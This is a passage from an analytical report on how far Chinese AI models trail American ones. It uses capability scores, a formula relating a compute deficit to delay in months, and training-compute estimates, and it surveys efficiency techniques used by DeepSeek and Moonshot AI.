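The table uses Epoch AI's September scores to calculate the lag in the same way for successive Chinese record-holders. The lower figure is measured from the first American model that outscored the Chinese model, and the higher figure is measured from the last American record-holder that the Chinese model outscored.

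| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3–3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5–8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0–6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 |

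The lag grew during 2025 and then shrank until July 2026. These dates are the most favourable for China, because the lag grows between releases. A difference of a month or so is within the scores' margin of error. Over the whole period, the lag in general capability shows no lasting trend. By autumn 2026 it was back to around six months, about the same as in the spring.

According to AISI, the lag on hacking tasks shortened between 2025 and June 2026, but K3's results don't show whether it kept shortening after the American models' jump. The gap in ECI points has grown since Astra, so the forward-looking gap has probably grown too, unless Chinese laboratories have sped up. Ahmed reports a forecast that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which would be further behind than any record-holder in the table.

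## How long a delay should the compute gap cause?

The best Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, while estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from nearly five times to almost fifty. Compute and training methods both improve so quickly that a laboratory with a large compute deficit can still be only months behind, so the short delay does not show that chips matter little.

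### A formula for the delay

A model's capability depends on how much compute was used to train it and how good the methods were. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. If a laboratory uses five times as much compute as it did a year ago, and better methods get three times as much out of each operation, its effective compute has grown 15-fold.

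Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *G* every year. A follower uses the same methods but has only 1/*R* of the leader's training compute. If the leader starts with one unit, then after *t* years it has *G*^*t* units and the follower has *G*^*t* / *R*. The follower's delay, *D*, is the number of years since the leader had that much, so *G*^*t* / *R* = *G*^(*t* − *D*). The *t* cancels out, which leaves *G*^*D* = *R*, or

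*D* = ln *R* / ln *G*

where ln is the natural logarithm. As long as *R* and *G* stay the same, so does the delay, even though the difference in the number of operations gets bigger every year.

One factor in *G* is the growth in training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at fivefold a year. At that rate, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute is a year behind if methods never improve. If methods also improve threefold a year, *G* is 15 and the delay drops to seven months, because the follower reaches each level with newer methods than the leader used.

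How fast methods improve is much less certain. Epoch AI's range runs from no improvement (onefold) to fiftyfold a year. The table gives the delay in months for both extremes and two rates in between, assuming in each case that compute grows fivefold a year.

| Leader's compute divided by follower's | Methods don't improve | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
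| 2 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 24.0 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 16.2 | 10.0 |

In the two middle columns, a tenfold deficit causes a delay of eight to ten months, and a 25-fold deficit causes a delay of 11 to 14 months. Each doubling of the deficit adds only two to three months, whether from twofold to fourfold or from 50-fold to 100-fold. A measure that halved Chinese laboratories' training compute would therefore set them back two to three months, and a new source of chips that doubled it would move them ahead by the same amount.

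The formula can also be used to estimate the compute deficit from the delay. A seven-month delay implies a deficit of about five times if methods improve threefold a year, or seven times if they improve sixfold. The United States has nearly five times as much installed compute as China, so a compute shortage could explain the entire measured delay. This does not prove that it does, and across the full range of possible rates of improvement in methods, the implied deficit could be from 2.6 to 25 times.

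Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead looks ambitious by this standard. At the two middle rates, a 12-month delay requires a 15- to 30-fold compute deficit, which is roughly IFP's ratio for 2026 chips with no exports or smuggling. A 24-month delay requires a 225- to 900-fold deficit, far beyond any published estimate. Anthropic could still be right about the longer lead, but only if a chip shortage also slows the discovery of better methods or Chinese laboratories lose access to American methods, neither of which the formula includes.

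A constant lag also requires a constant ratio of American to Chinese training compute. If American compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese compute only 2.5-fold, the ratio would double every year and the lag would grow by two to three months a year. That would have added well over half a year to the lag since 2023, but the measured lag shows no such trend.

### How much compute the largest runs used

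In the formula, *R* is the ratio of the compute used in two laboratories' training runs, which can't be calculated from national totals. Some developers publish enough detail for outsiders to estimate the compute used in a single run.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Active parameters are the ones a mixture-of-experts model uses for any one token. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on an earlier model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. Multiplying these by six gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

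The same rule works for newer Chinese models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 104 billion active parameters. Pre-training took about 10 × 10²⁴ operations if Moonshot used as many tokens as it did for K2, or about 21 × 10²⁴ if it used as many as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro.

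The other compute figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates, with the institute's own confidence ratings.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 | Confident | 133.1 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 139.1 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 146.9 |
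| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 3.0 | Confident | 140.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 15 | Speculative | 143.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 | Pre-training only | 149.2 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 10–21 | Pre-training only, tokens assumed | 157.3 |

Kimi K3 may have needed no more pre-training compute than GPT-4 did three years earlier, yet it scores 31 points higher. That is good evidence that methods have improved greatly and that Chinese training runs are small by American standards.

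The size of the compute gap depends on which models are compared. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 used about 22 times as much compute as Kimi K2 and four times as much as Qwen3-Max, while Grok 4 used 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max. The formula predicts that a 22-fold deficit would put Kimi K2 behind by 11 to 14 months, but it was seven to ten months behind.

Grok 4 came out four weeks before GPT-5 and used seven or eight times as much compute, but scored three points lower. Even if both compute estimates are off by a factor of two, xAI got much less out of its compute than OpenAI. If two American companies can differ this much, the assumption that Chinese and American companies have equal methods is only a rough approximation.

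From DeepSeek V3 to Kimi K3, the compute used in Chinese flagship training runs grew two- to threefold a year. If American runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the gap should have widened by two to four months a year. It didn't, so either American growth slowed or Chinese laboratories made up the difference in other ways. GPT-5's estimated training compute is only about three times GPT-4's, though it came out 29 months later, which suggests that OpenAI, at least, got much of its progress from something other than larger runs.

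Nobody outside the companies has reliable compute figures for the closed American models of 2026, so the current ratio is unknown. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos Preview has ten trillion parameters, about three and a half times as many as K3. Even if the rumour is true, the ratio would still be unknown, because training compute depends on how many of those parameters are active and how much text Anthropic trained it on.

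### How fast methods improve

Comparing models that reached similar scores with different amounts of compute gives a rough estimate of how fast methods improve. DeepSeek V3 scored seven points higher than GPT-4 had 21 months earlier, using about a sixth of the compute. If the compute estimates are right, methods therefore improved at least 2.8-fold a year over that period.

Moonshot AI gives a similar figure, claiming that changes to K3's architecture, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. The company chose how to measure this and had no reason to understate the gain. K3 also used between three and seven times as much pre-training compute as K2. Combined with the claimed efficiency gain, this means effective compute grew between 8-fold and 17-fold in a year. The upper end of that range is close to the *G* of 15 used above.

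Other comparisons suggest much faster progress. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the compute, which implies that efficiency improved roughly 15-fold a year. But the rate drops below sixfold if GPT-5 took half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, and counting V4 Pro's later training would lower it again. DeepSeek could also have learned from the outputs of better models, which would make its methods look more efficient than they were.

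*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model activates at most 16 billion parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for V4 Pro, yet performs about equally in DeepSeek's tests before any fine-tuning. DeepSeek therefore cut the compute per token to about a third in five months. Training compute fell by the same proportion only if both models were trained on a similar number of tokens, and the company attributes part of the gain to better training data.

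Progress in methods also comes in jumps. Epoch AI finds that the record for earlier kinds of model rose by only six points a year, less than half the rate since reasoning models appeared. A smooth rate of threefold or sixfold hides these jumps. If a new method makes a big difference and takes few resources to copy, a follower can catch up suddenly, as DeepSeek did in January 2025 when it released R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. The lag grows again once the leader puts more compute into the method.

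### When new methods arrive late

The formula assumes that the follower gets every new method at the same moment as the leader. American frontier laboratories keep many of theirs secret, so a more realistic version gives the follower the methods the leader had some time ago. If methods improve by a factor *a* each year and reach the follower after *s* years, the delay becomes

*D* = (ln *R* + *s* ln *a*) / ln *G*

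A six-month wait for methods adds about two and a half months to the delay if methods improve threefold a year, and three months if they improve sixfold. It adds less than six months because the follower's compute keeps growing in the meantime. With this wait included, a seven-month gap implies that the leader has only about three times the follower's compute, instead of five to seven times.

Methods also spread unevenly between the countries. Chinese laboratories publish much of their work, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, traces several parts of K3 to earlier DeepSeek models. American companies can read the same reports. If Chinese laboratories still got twice as much out of each operation as American ones, they would cut their delay by two to three months, the same reduction they would get from doubling their compute.

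### Compute for experiments

How much compute laboratories use for experiments affects which ratio belongs in the formula. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai with OpenAI, using stock-market filings for the first two and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They estimated the cost of each final training run from the number of operations, an assumed range for how busy the chips were, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

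| Company | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final runs | Approximate cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai (year to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax (year to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

OpenAI outspent MiniMax by 35 to one overall but by only 15 to one on final runs. If MiniMax could learn from others which ideas work and skip most of the experiments, the smaller ratio is the right one for the formula. If it had to make its own discoveries, the larger ratio is more appropriate and adds three to four months to the expected delay. Anthropic's argument about compounding depends on the second case.

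Denain and Wu point out that a follower should be able to spend a larger share of its compute on final training runs, because the leader has already tested many of the alternatives. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai hardly does. MiniMax's share depends on a rough estimate for its video model, Hailuo, and could be as low as 12 percent without it. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies.

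Z.ai's accounts allow one of the few tests of the formula that use a follower's published spending. OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on research and training compute and 18 times as much on final runs, so the formula implies a delay of 10 to 14 months. Z.ai's GLM-4.6, released at the end of September 2025, was 9 to 13 months behind the American frontier. That is close to the prediction, but the spending ratio is uncertain. It could be higher, because OpenAI's figure is for an earlier period when it was probably spending less, or lower, because Z.ai's figure leaves out the machines it owns.

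### Compute after pre-training

Estimates based on parameters and tokens leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. This can take a lot of compute. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated computing environments while training and testing K3. It also trained nine specialised teacher models and combined their abilities in the final model. K3's total training compute is therefore higher than its pre-training compute, but nobody has published by how much. The same is true of its American rivals.

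Two DeepSeek models suggest how much this later work matters. V4 Flash has 13 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, so it took about a quarter of V4 Pro's pre-training compute. If effective compute alone determined scores on Epoch AI's index, V4 Pro should lead by six or seven points. But when DeepSeek updated both models in the summer of 2026, Flash scored 154.4 and Pro scored 155.2, a difference well within the margin of error.

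This comparison holds methods and dates nearly constant, at least if the updates kept the original model sizes, so it is evidence against the idea that more pre-training always produces a proportionate lead. But DeepSeek may have used Pro to help train Flash, in which case Flash also benefited from Pro's compute. The index may also miss things that larger models do better.

Moonshot drew the opposite lesson. According to genaiassembling's summary, the K3 report argues that developers of open models have put too much effort into post-training and too little into larger base models. Moonshot expects that if these developers all keep refining base models of about the same size, their models will converge while the best closed models pull ahead. The company then built a model with twice as many active parameters as V4 Pro and took the lead among Chinese developers.

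### Do laboratories with more compute lead?

If compute sets the pace, companies with more of it should have better models. The table shows the lag of seven companies' best models on Epoch AI's list as of August 2026, calculated in the same way as in the earlier table of Chinese record-holders. It omits OpenAI and Anthropic because they were setting the records.

| Company | Country | Model | ECI | Months behind at release |
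|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3–6.2 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9–5.8 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2–8.0 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro (August update) | 155.2 | 6.2–8.0 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 5.9–7.8 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 6.9–8.3 |

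The ranking of Chinese companies doesn't follow their compute. Alibaba has its $53 billion investment plan, while Moonshot is a start-up whose president, Yutong Zhang, said that it "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). If Alibaba had trained its flagship, Qwen 3.8 Max, with five times as much compute as Moonshot and equally good methods, it should have been six or seven months ahead. Qwen 3.8 Max came out two weeks after Moonshot's K3 and scored about a point lower.

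The abundance view predicts that a start-up can beat a much richer company, but this case is not yet a strong test. The scores of K3, Qwen and DeepSeek are within each other's margins of error. Alibaba has cloud customers to serve and many smaller models to train, so its flagship may not get much more compute than Moonshot's. K3 was a large training run by Chinese standards, so it is weak evidence that a laboratory can do without compute. ByteDance, which probably has the most compute of any Chinese developer, has no model on Epoch AI's list.

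The rate of improvement doesn't follow compute closely either. scaling01 calculated in July that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year and OpenAI 14.3, although OpenAI had spent more than 20 times as much on research and training compute. But Z.ai started further behind, and catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier.

The American results are a bigger problem for the denial view. By IFP's estimate, Google owns more compute than all Chinese developers together can use, yet its best model scored slightly below K3 and came out a month later. Meta and xAI were six to eight months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, no closer than DeepSeek. Export controls cannot explain any of these delays. At the middle rates in the formula, a six-month delay is equivalent to having a quarter or a fifth as much effective compute, so differences in methods, management or priorities can evidently set a company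 back as much as a compute gap of that size.

Google's position is partly due to timing and its own choices. Gemini 3.7 Flash is one of its smaller models, and Epoch AI's list has no larger Gemini Pro model after February 2026. Google also rents chips to other companies, so it can't use all of its compute for its own models. These explanations fit xAI less well, which trained the two largest runs with published compute estimates and did not take the lead with either.

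Access to chips does not guarantee that a company will keep up. The French company Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, but its Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scored slightly below a model that OpenAI had released 16 months earlier. Medium 3.5 is not a very large model, and Mistral has much less money than the American leaders, but its lag is still two to three times as long as that of the best Chinese laboratories, which work under export controls.

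Setting a new record, however, seems to require a lot of compute. Between September 2024 and August 2026, 13 models set a new record on Epoch AI's index. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic, all companies with far more compute than any Chinese start-up. No laboratory with little compute has set a record, though such laboratories have repeatedly come within half a year of the frontier, and some with plenty of compute have done no better.

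## How do Chinese laboratories train on fewer and older chips?

A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy the best chips can use a larger number of weaker ones, or it can design models and software that need less computation for the same result. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have relied heavily on the second approach and have published many of their methods.

### Replacing H100s with weaker chips

A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be about three quarters the size of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but in a real run it might average 35 percent of that, because it often waits for data from memory or other chips. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would finish the run in about 84 days. The table shows what it would take to finish in the same time with either of two weaker Nvidia chips, if they also reached 35 percent of their peak.

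| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Chips needed | Rated power of the chips | Electricity over 84 days | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 20,000 | 14 MW | 28 GWh | 3.35 |
| A100 | 312 | 63,000 | 25 MW | 51 GWh | 2.0 |
| H20 | 148 | 134,000 | 54 MW | 108 GWh | 4.0 |

China has enough of these chips for such a run. It would take about a third of the A100s that Chinese customers bought before the first controls, or 9 percent of the H20s they bought later. Getting that many into one laboratory's cluster is the hard part. Much larger runs would strain even the national supply. Training Grok 4 took ten times as many operations, and doing that in 84 days would take 1.3 million H20s, nearly all that China bought legally.

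The table understates how many weaker chips a laboratory would need. In each training step, the chips split the calculations and then exchange results. With more chips, each has less to calculate, but the time spent exchanging results doesn't fall in proportion, so it takes up a larger share of each step. The larger cluster also needs more cables and switches.

Larger clusters also fail more often. Suppose each chip, together with its share of the server and cables, breaks down once in five years. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would then have a failure about every two hours, and a cluster of 134,000 H20s would have one about every 20 minutes. If each failure stopped the run for ten minutes, the H100 cluster would lose about 7 percent of its time and the H20 cluster about a third. Laboratories reduce this loss by saving their progress often and keeping spare machines ready, but the spares increase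 the number of chips they need.

Cheap electricity does little to offset the cost of acquiring and connecting so many more chips. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for the chips alone would cost $2.3 million with H100s, $4.1 million with A100s and $8.6 million with H20s. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half. The full discount would bring the A100 bill below that of H100s at the undiscounted rate, but the H20 bill would still be $4.3 million. Electricity is a small part of the total, since renting 20,000 H100s for 84 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $80 million.

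The H20 is much better at inference than at training. To generate each token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, but it can use one read for all the answers it is generating at the time. If each parameter takes up one byte, an H20 reaches its full arithmetic speed at about 40 simultaneous answers. Below that number, memory bandwidth limits speed and the H20 is about a fifth faster than an H100, but above it the H100 pulls ahead. Long conversations shift the advantage back towards the H20, because the chip must also read separate stored data for each one.

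Older chips also lose their value for inference more slowly than for training, because memory bandwidth improves more slowly than arithmetic speed.

Looser export rules would reduce the need for such substitution. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculated that proposed rule changes could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The gap would shrink by a factor of 6.7, which is also the ratio of an H200's speed to an H20's.

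### Using only part of the model for each token

DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, combined several methods for getting more out of limited hardware. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes most of them in enough detail to follow.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers each contain 256 small networks, called experts, and one more that processes every token. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by score. V3 therefore uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5 percent, for each token.

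Training a conventional model with 671 billion parameters on the same text would take 18 times as many operations, but that model would probably be better, so the technique's actual saving is smaller. The technique doesn't reduce memory use, because the cluster still has to hold all 671 billion parameters.

If the router sends too much work to a few experts, the chips that hold them take longer and the other chips sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven routing during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable bonus, which it lowers after a training step if the expert had too much work and raises if it had too little. The bonus affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

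### Compressing the memory of earlier text

When a language model generates a new token, it uses information from all the earlier ones through a process called attention. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, known as keys and values. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill much of a chip's memory.

V3 stores a much shorter list of numbers for each token and computes the keys and values from it when needed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this shrinks the cache by up to 93.3 percent. More conversations then fit on each chip, and the chip reads less data for each new token.

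The compressed cache helps much more with inference than with pre-training. DeepSeek taught V3 to handle long texts only after pre-training, in a stage that took about 4 percent of the total chip time. The cache has since become more useful for training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write a very large number of long attempts.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Using 8 bits for each number instead of 16 doubles an H800's theoretical speed and halves the memory and bandwidth those numbers need. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range of values, so if the software scales a whole table to fit its largest entry, many small entries round to zero.

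DeepSeek scales its 8-bit numbers in small groups, so that an unusually large value affects only the others in its group. A group is 128 of the values passing through the model, or a 128-by-128 block of parameters. The H800 loses precision when it adds up long series of products in 8-bit mode, so DeepSeek moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip every 128 terms. DeepSeek also uses more precise numbers for the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and attention.

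DeepSeek compared this method with 16-bit training on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens for each. The difference in prediction error stayed below 0.25 percent, which DeepSeek considers within the normal variation between runs.

The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so it cannot use 8-bit training. In theory, it takes about three A100s to match one H100 training in 16-bit, and about six if the H100 switches to 8-bit.

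### Keeping chips busy while data moves

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, with eight chips in each server. The chips could exchange data at 160 gigabytes a second within a server but only 50 between servers. A mixture-of-experts model like V3 has to send tokens between servers constantly. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as calculation, so without a remedy the chips would have been idle roughly half the time.

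DeepSeek reduced traffic between servers by sending each token to experts on at most four of them. One copy goes to each server over the slow link, and the receiving chip passes it to other chips in the same server over the fast one.

DeepSeek then hid most of the remaining delay with a scheduling method called DualPipe. It spreads the model's layers over a chain of chips and feeds batches of text in from both ends. While a chip waits to send or receive data for one batch, it calculates for another. The drawbacks are that each chip has to hold two copies of its parameters and that DeepSeek reserves 20 of the chip's processing units for moving data.

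### What DeepSeek V3's $5.6 million paid for

V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per token for each of its 37 billion active parameters, over 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports that this stage used 2.664 million H800-hours, which is 54 days on 2,048 chips.

Each chip therefore averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, which is 35 percent of an H800's peak 16-bit speed but only 17 percent of its 8-bit peak. The true rate was somewhat higher because this count omits some attention operations, but most of the chips' theoretical 8-bit capacity still went unused.

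| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is an estimate of what renting the chips for the final training run would cost. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data collection and the cost of owning a cluster. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, buying the 2,048 H800s alone would have cost about $61 million.

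DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to generate some of the material for V3's post-training, and the 5,000 hours don't include the computing used to make R1.

Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6 to 22.6 percent of research and training compute at the three companies they studied. If the same was true of DeepSeek, developing V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million in compute. That is still very little by American standards, but roughly four to ten times the headline figure.

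### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's 2026 flagship model, V4 Pro, activates only 3 percent of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Pre-training it at the speed V3's H800 chips reached would have taken 7.9 million chip-hours, or 33 days on 10,000 chips.

The largest savings come with long texts. V4 uses two kinds of attention layer. One merges the cached data of several neighbouring tokens into a single entry and reads only the most relevant entries. The other merges many more tokens into each entry and reads all of them. Both also keep the most recent tokens in full. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per new token and 10 percent of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 did, even though it activates more parameters.

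DeepSeek also moved from 8 bits to 4 for the experts' parameters, and used post-training to adapt the model to the lower precision. This saves memory, but existing chips don't multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones any faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek expects that future hardware could be a third more efficient at this mixed multiplication.

V4's software divides the experts into small groups. The chip starts calculating as soon as one group has its data, while data for the next group is still arriving. DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference, and up to 1.96 times for tasks where delays matter most, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

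DeepSeek also calculated that, for V4 Pro's experts, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to keep up with 6.1 trillion operations a second. By that rule, an H800 at its 8-bit peak needs about 320 gigabytes a second, over six times what V3's links between servers provided, while an H20 needs only 48. H20s therefore largely avoid the problem that DualPipe was designed to solve, though they still compute slowly. By the same rule, Huawei's fast links between weak chips should suit mixture-of-experts models like V4 Pro well.

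It is unclear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* reported that V4 was trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek has described testing its communication software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but those tests don't show which chips it used for pre-training. Months later, DeepSeek's plans to pre-train V5 on Ascends were reported as news, which suggests that it had not already pre-trained a flagship model on them.

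### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses about 16 of them for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, based on the model's published settings, that 69 of K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use full attention. A Kimi Delta Attention layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with each new token, so its memory use doesn't grow as the text gets longer. The summary can lose details, but the model can look them up through the full-attention layers.

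A second change, Attention Residuals, lets each layer in K3 draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, rather than receiving the sum of them all as in a standard model.

Storing one 16-bit copy of K3's parameters takes 5.56 terabytes, the memory of about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training requires several times more memory for intermediate results and corrections. According to an analysis published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Moonshot's software either keeps each intermediate result on the chip, compresses it to 8 bits, moves it to the server's ordinary memory, or deletes it and recalculates it later.

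Moonshot claims on its Kimi website that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. If so, a run that would have needed 20,000 H100s with K2's methods would need only 8,000 with K3's. On H20s, the same run would need about 53,000 chips instead of 134,000.

Outsiders cannot check the claim because Moonshot AI has not disclosed which chips it used for K3's main training run, how many there were, how long they ran or how many tokens it trained on. Independent evidence on Kimi Delta Attention comes from much smaller models. The largest in *Complex KDA* (2026) had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. In those tests, the advantage of this type of attention over standard attention shrank when small models trained on far more text than their size called for. The fitted trends did not clearly show this decline, and larger experiments could change them.

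Chinese laboratories saved some compute by avoiding wasted runs. Both K2 and V4 used Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that makes training faster and more stable. Moonshot modified Muon for K2 and reports no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training. Loss spikes are sudden jumps in error that can force a laboratory to return to an earlier save and repeat the work.

### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

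Luong argues that Chinese laboratories have produced a series of efficient methods partly because a shortage of compute drives them to look for alternatives to larger runs. That would support the abundance view, since a laboratory with better methods needs fewer chips. Jin and colleagues found a shift in Chinese research after 2022 that is consistent with Luong's argument, but it is only an association.

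DeepSeek's work on slow links looks like the clearest example, though export controls explain only part of it. The controls slowed the connections inside each H800 server but not the links between servers, which were as fast as those in a standard H100 cluster. DeepSeek would have had good reason to work around the limits of those links even with unrestricted chips.

The other main methods would also be worth using however much compute a laboratory had. A 10 percent improvement in efficiency saves far more for a company that spends $5 billion a year on compute than for one that spends $200 million. Mixture-of-experts models existed long before the controls, and Google published a well-known one in 2020. Luong writes that DeepSeek popularised large models of this kind among open developers, and that leading laboratories everywhere now use them.

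Efficient training methods narrow the gap in effective compute only while the follower's methods are better than the leader's. Once richer laboratories adopt the same methods, the gap in effective compute again matches the gap in chips. If both sides get 2.5 times as much from each operation, the follower reaches a given level of capability sooner but is no closer to the leader. Chinese laboratories usually publish their methods within weeks of releasing a model, so this period is short.

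Better chips can gain more from these designs than weaker ones. NVIDIA claims that its Blackwell-based GB200 system delivers 30 times the performance per watt of an H200 when running V4 Pro at similar speeds for users. The figure comes from the seller and covers only inference, but it shows why a Chinese design does not necessarily favour Chinese laboratories.

Another argument for abundance is that discovering better methods takes little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this with 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. It uses the original paper on each innovation to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was, then estimates how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits on compute.

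About half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more total operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took only eight chips of a type Nvidia released in 2016. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without training a whole model. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress", and that export controls would probably not slow it in rival countries either.

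This counts against Anthropic's argument that a compute shortage compounds, but several features of the study lead it to understate the compute needed to discover new methods. Papers rarely report failed experiments. Barnett counted only the work that introduced each idea, not later tests on large models, and he could not include the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He also left out post-training, the source of much recent progress. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed smaller experiments, so the limits might have blocked fewer innovations than he estimated.

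The study also covers only the discovery of methods. A laboratory with eight H100s might invent a better kind of attention, but it could not train K3. Laboratories can also use methods discovered elsewhere. Only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for V3 came from DeepSeek, and he thinks even that share is too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

Newer methods may need more compute. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number used rose about 2.5-fold a year. Some of that increase probably reflects the compute researchers had, not what they needed. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, almost a third as many as V3's pre-training. A thousand H100s could do that in about a month, which a lab could manage for one promising idea. But if only one idea in ten works, each success would take about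 as much compute as the low estimate for K3's pre-training.

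## How much do Chinese models owe to American ones?

Chinese laboratories can also save compute by learning from American models. If they do this at scale, part of China's progress depends on chips in American data centres, and a gap of about six months doesn't show that China's own chips are sufficient. A chip shortage also slows Chinese developers less while they have this help.

### What a stronger model can teach

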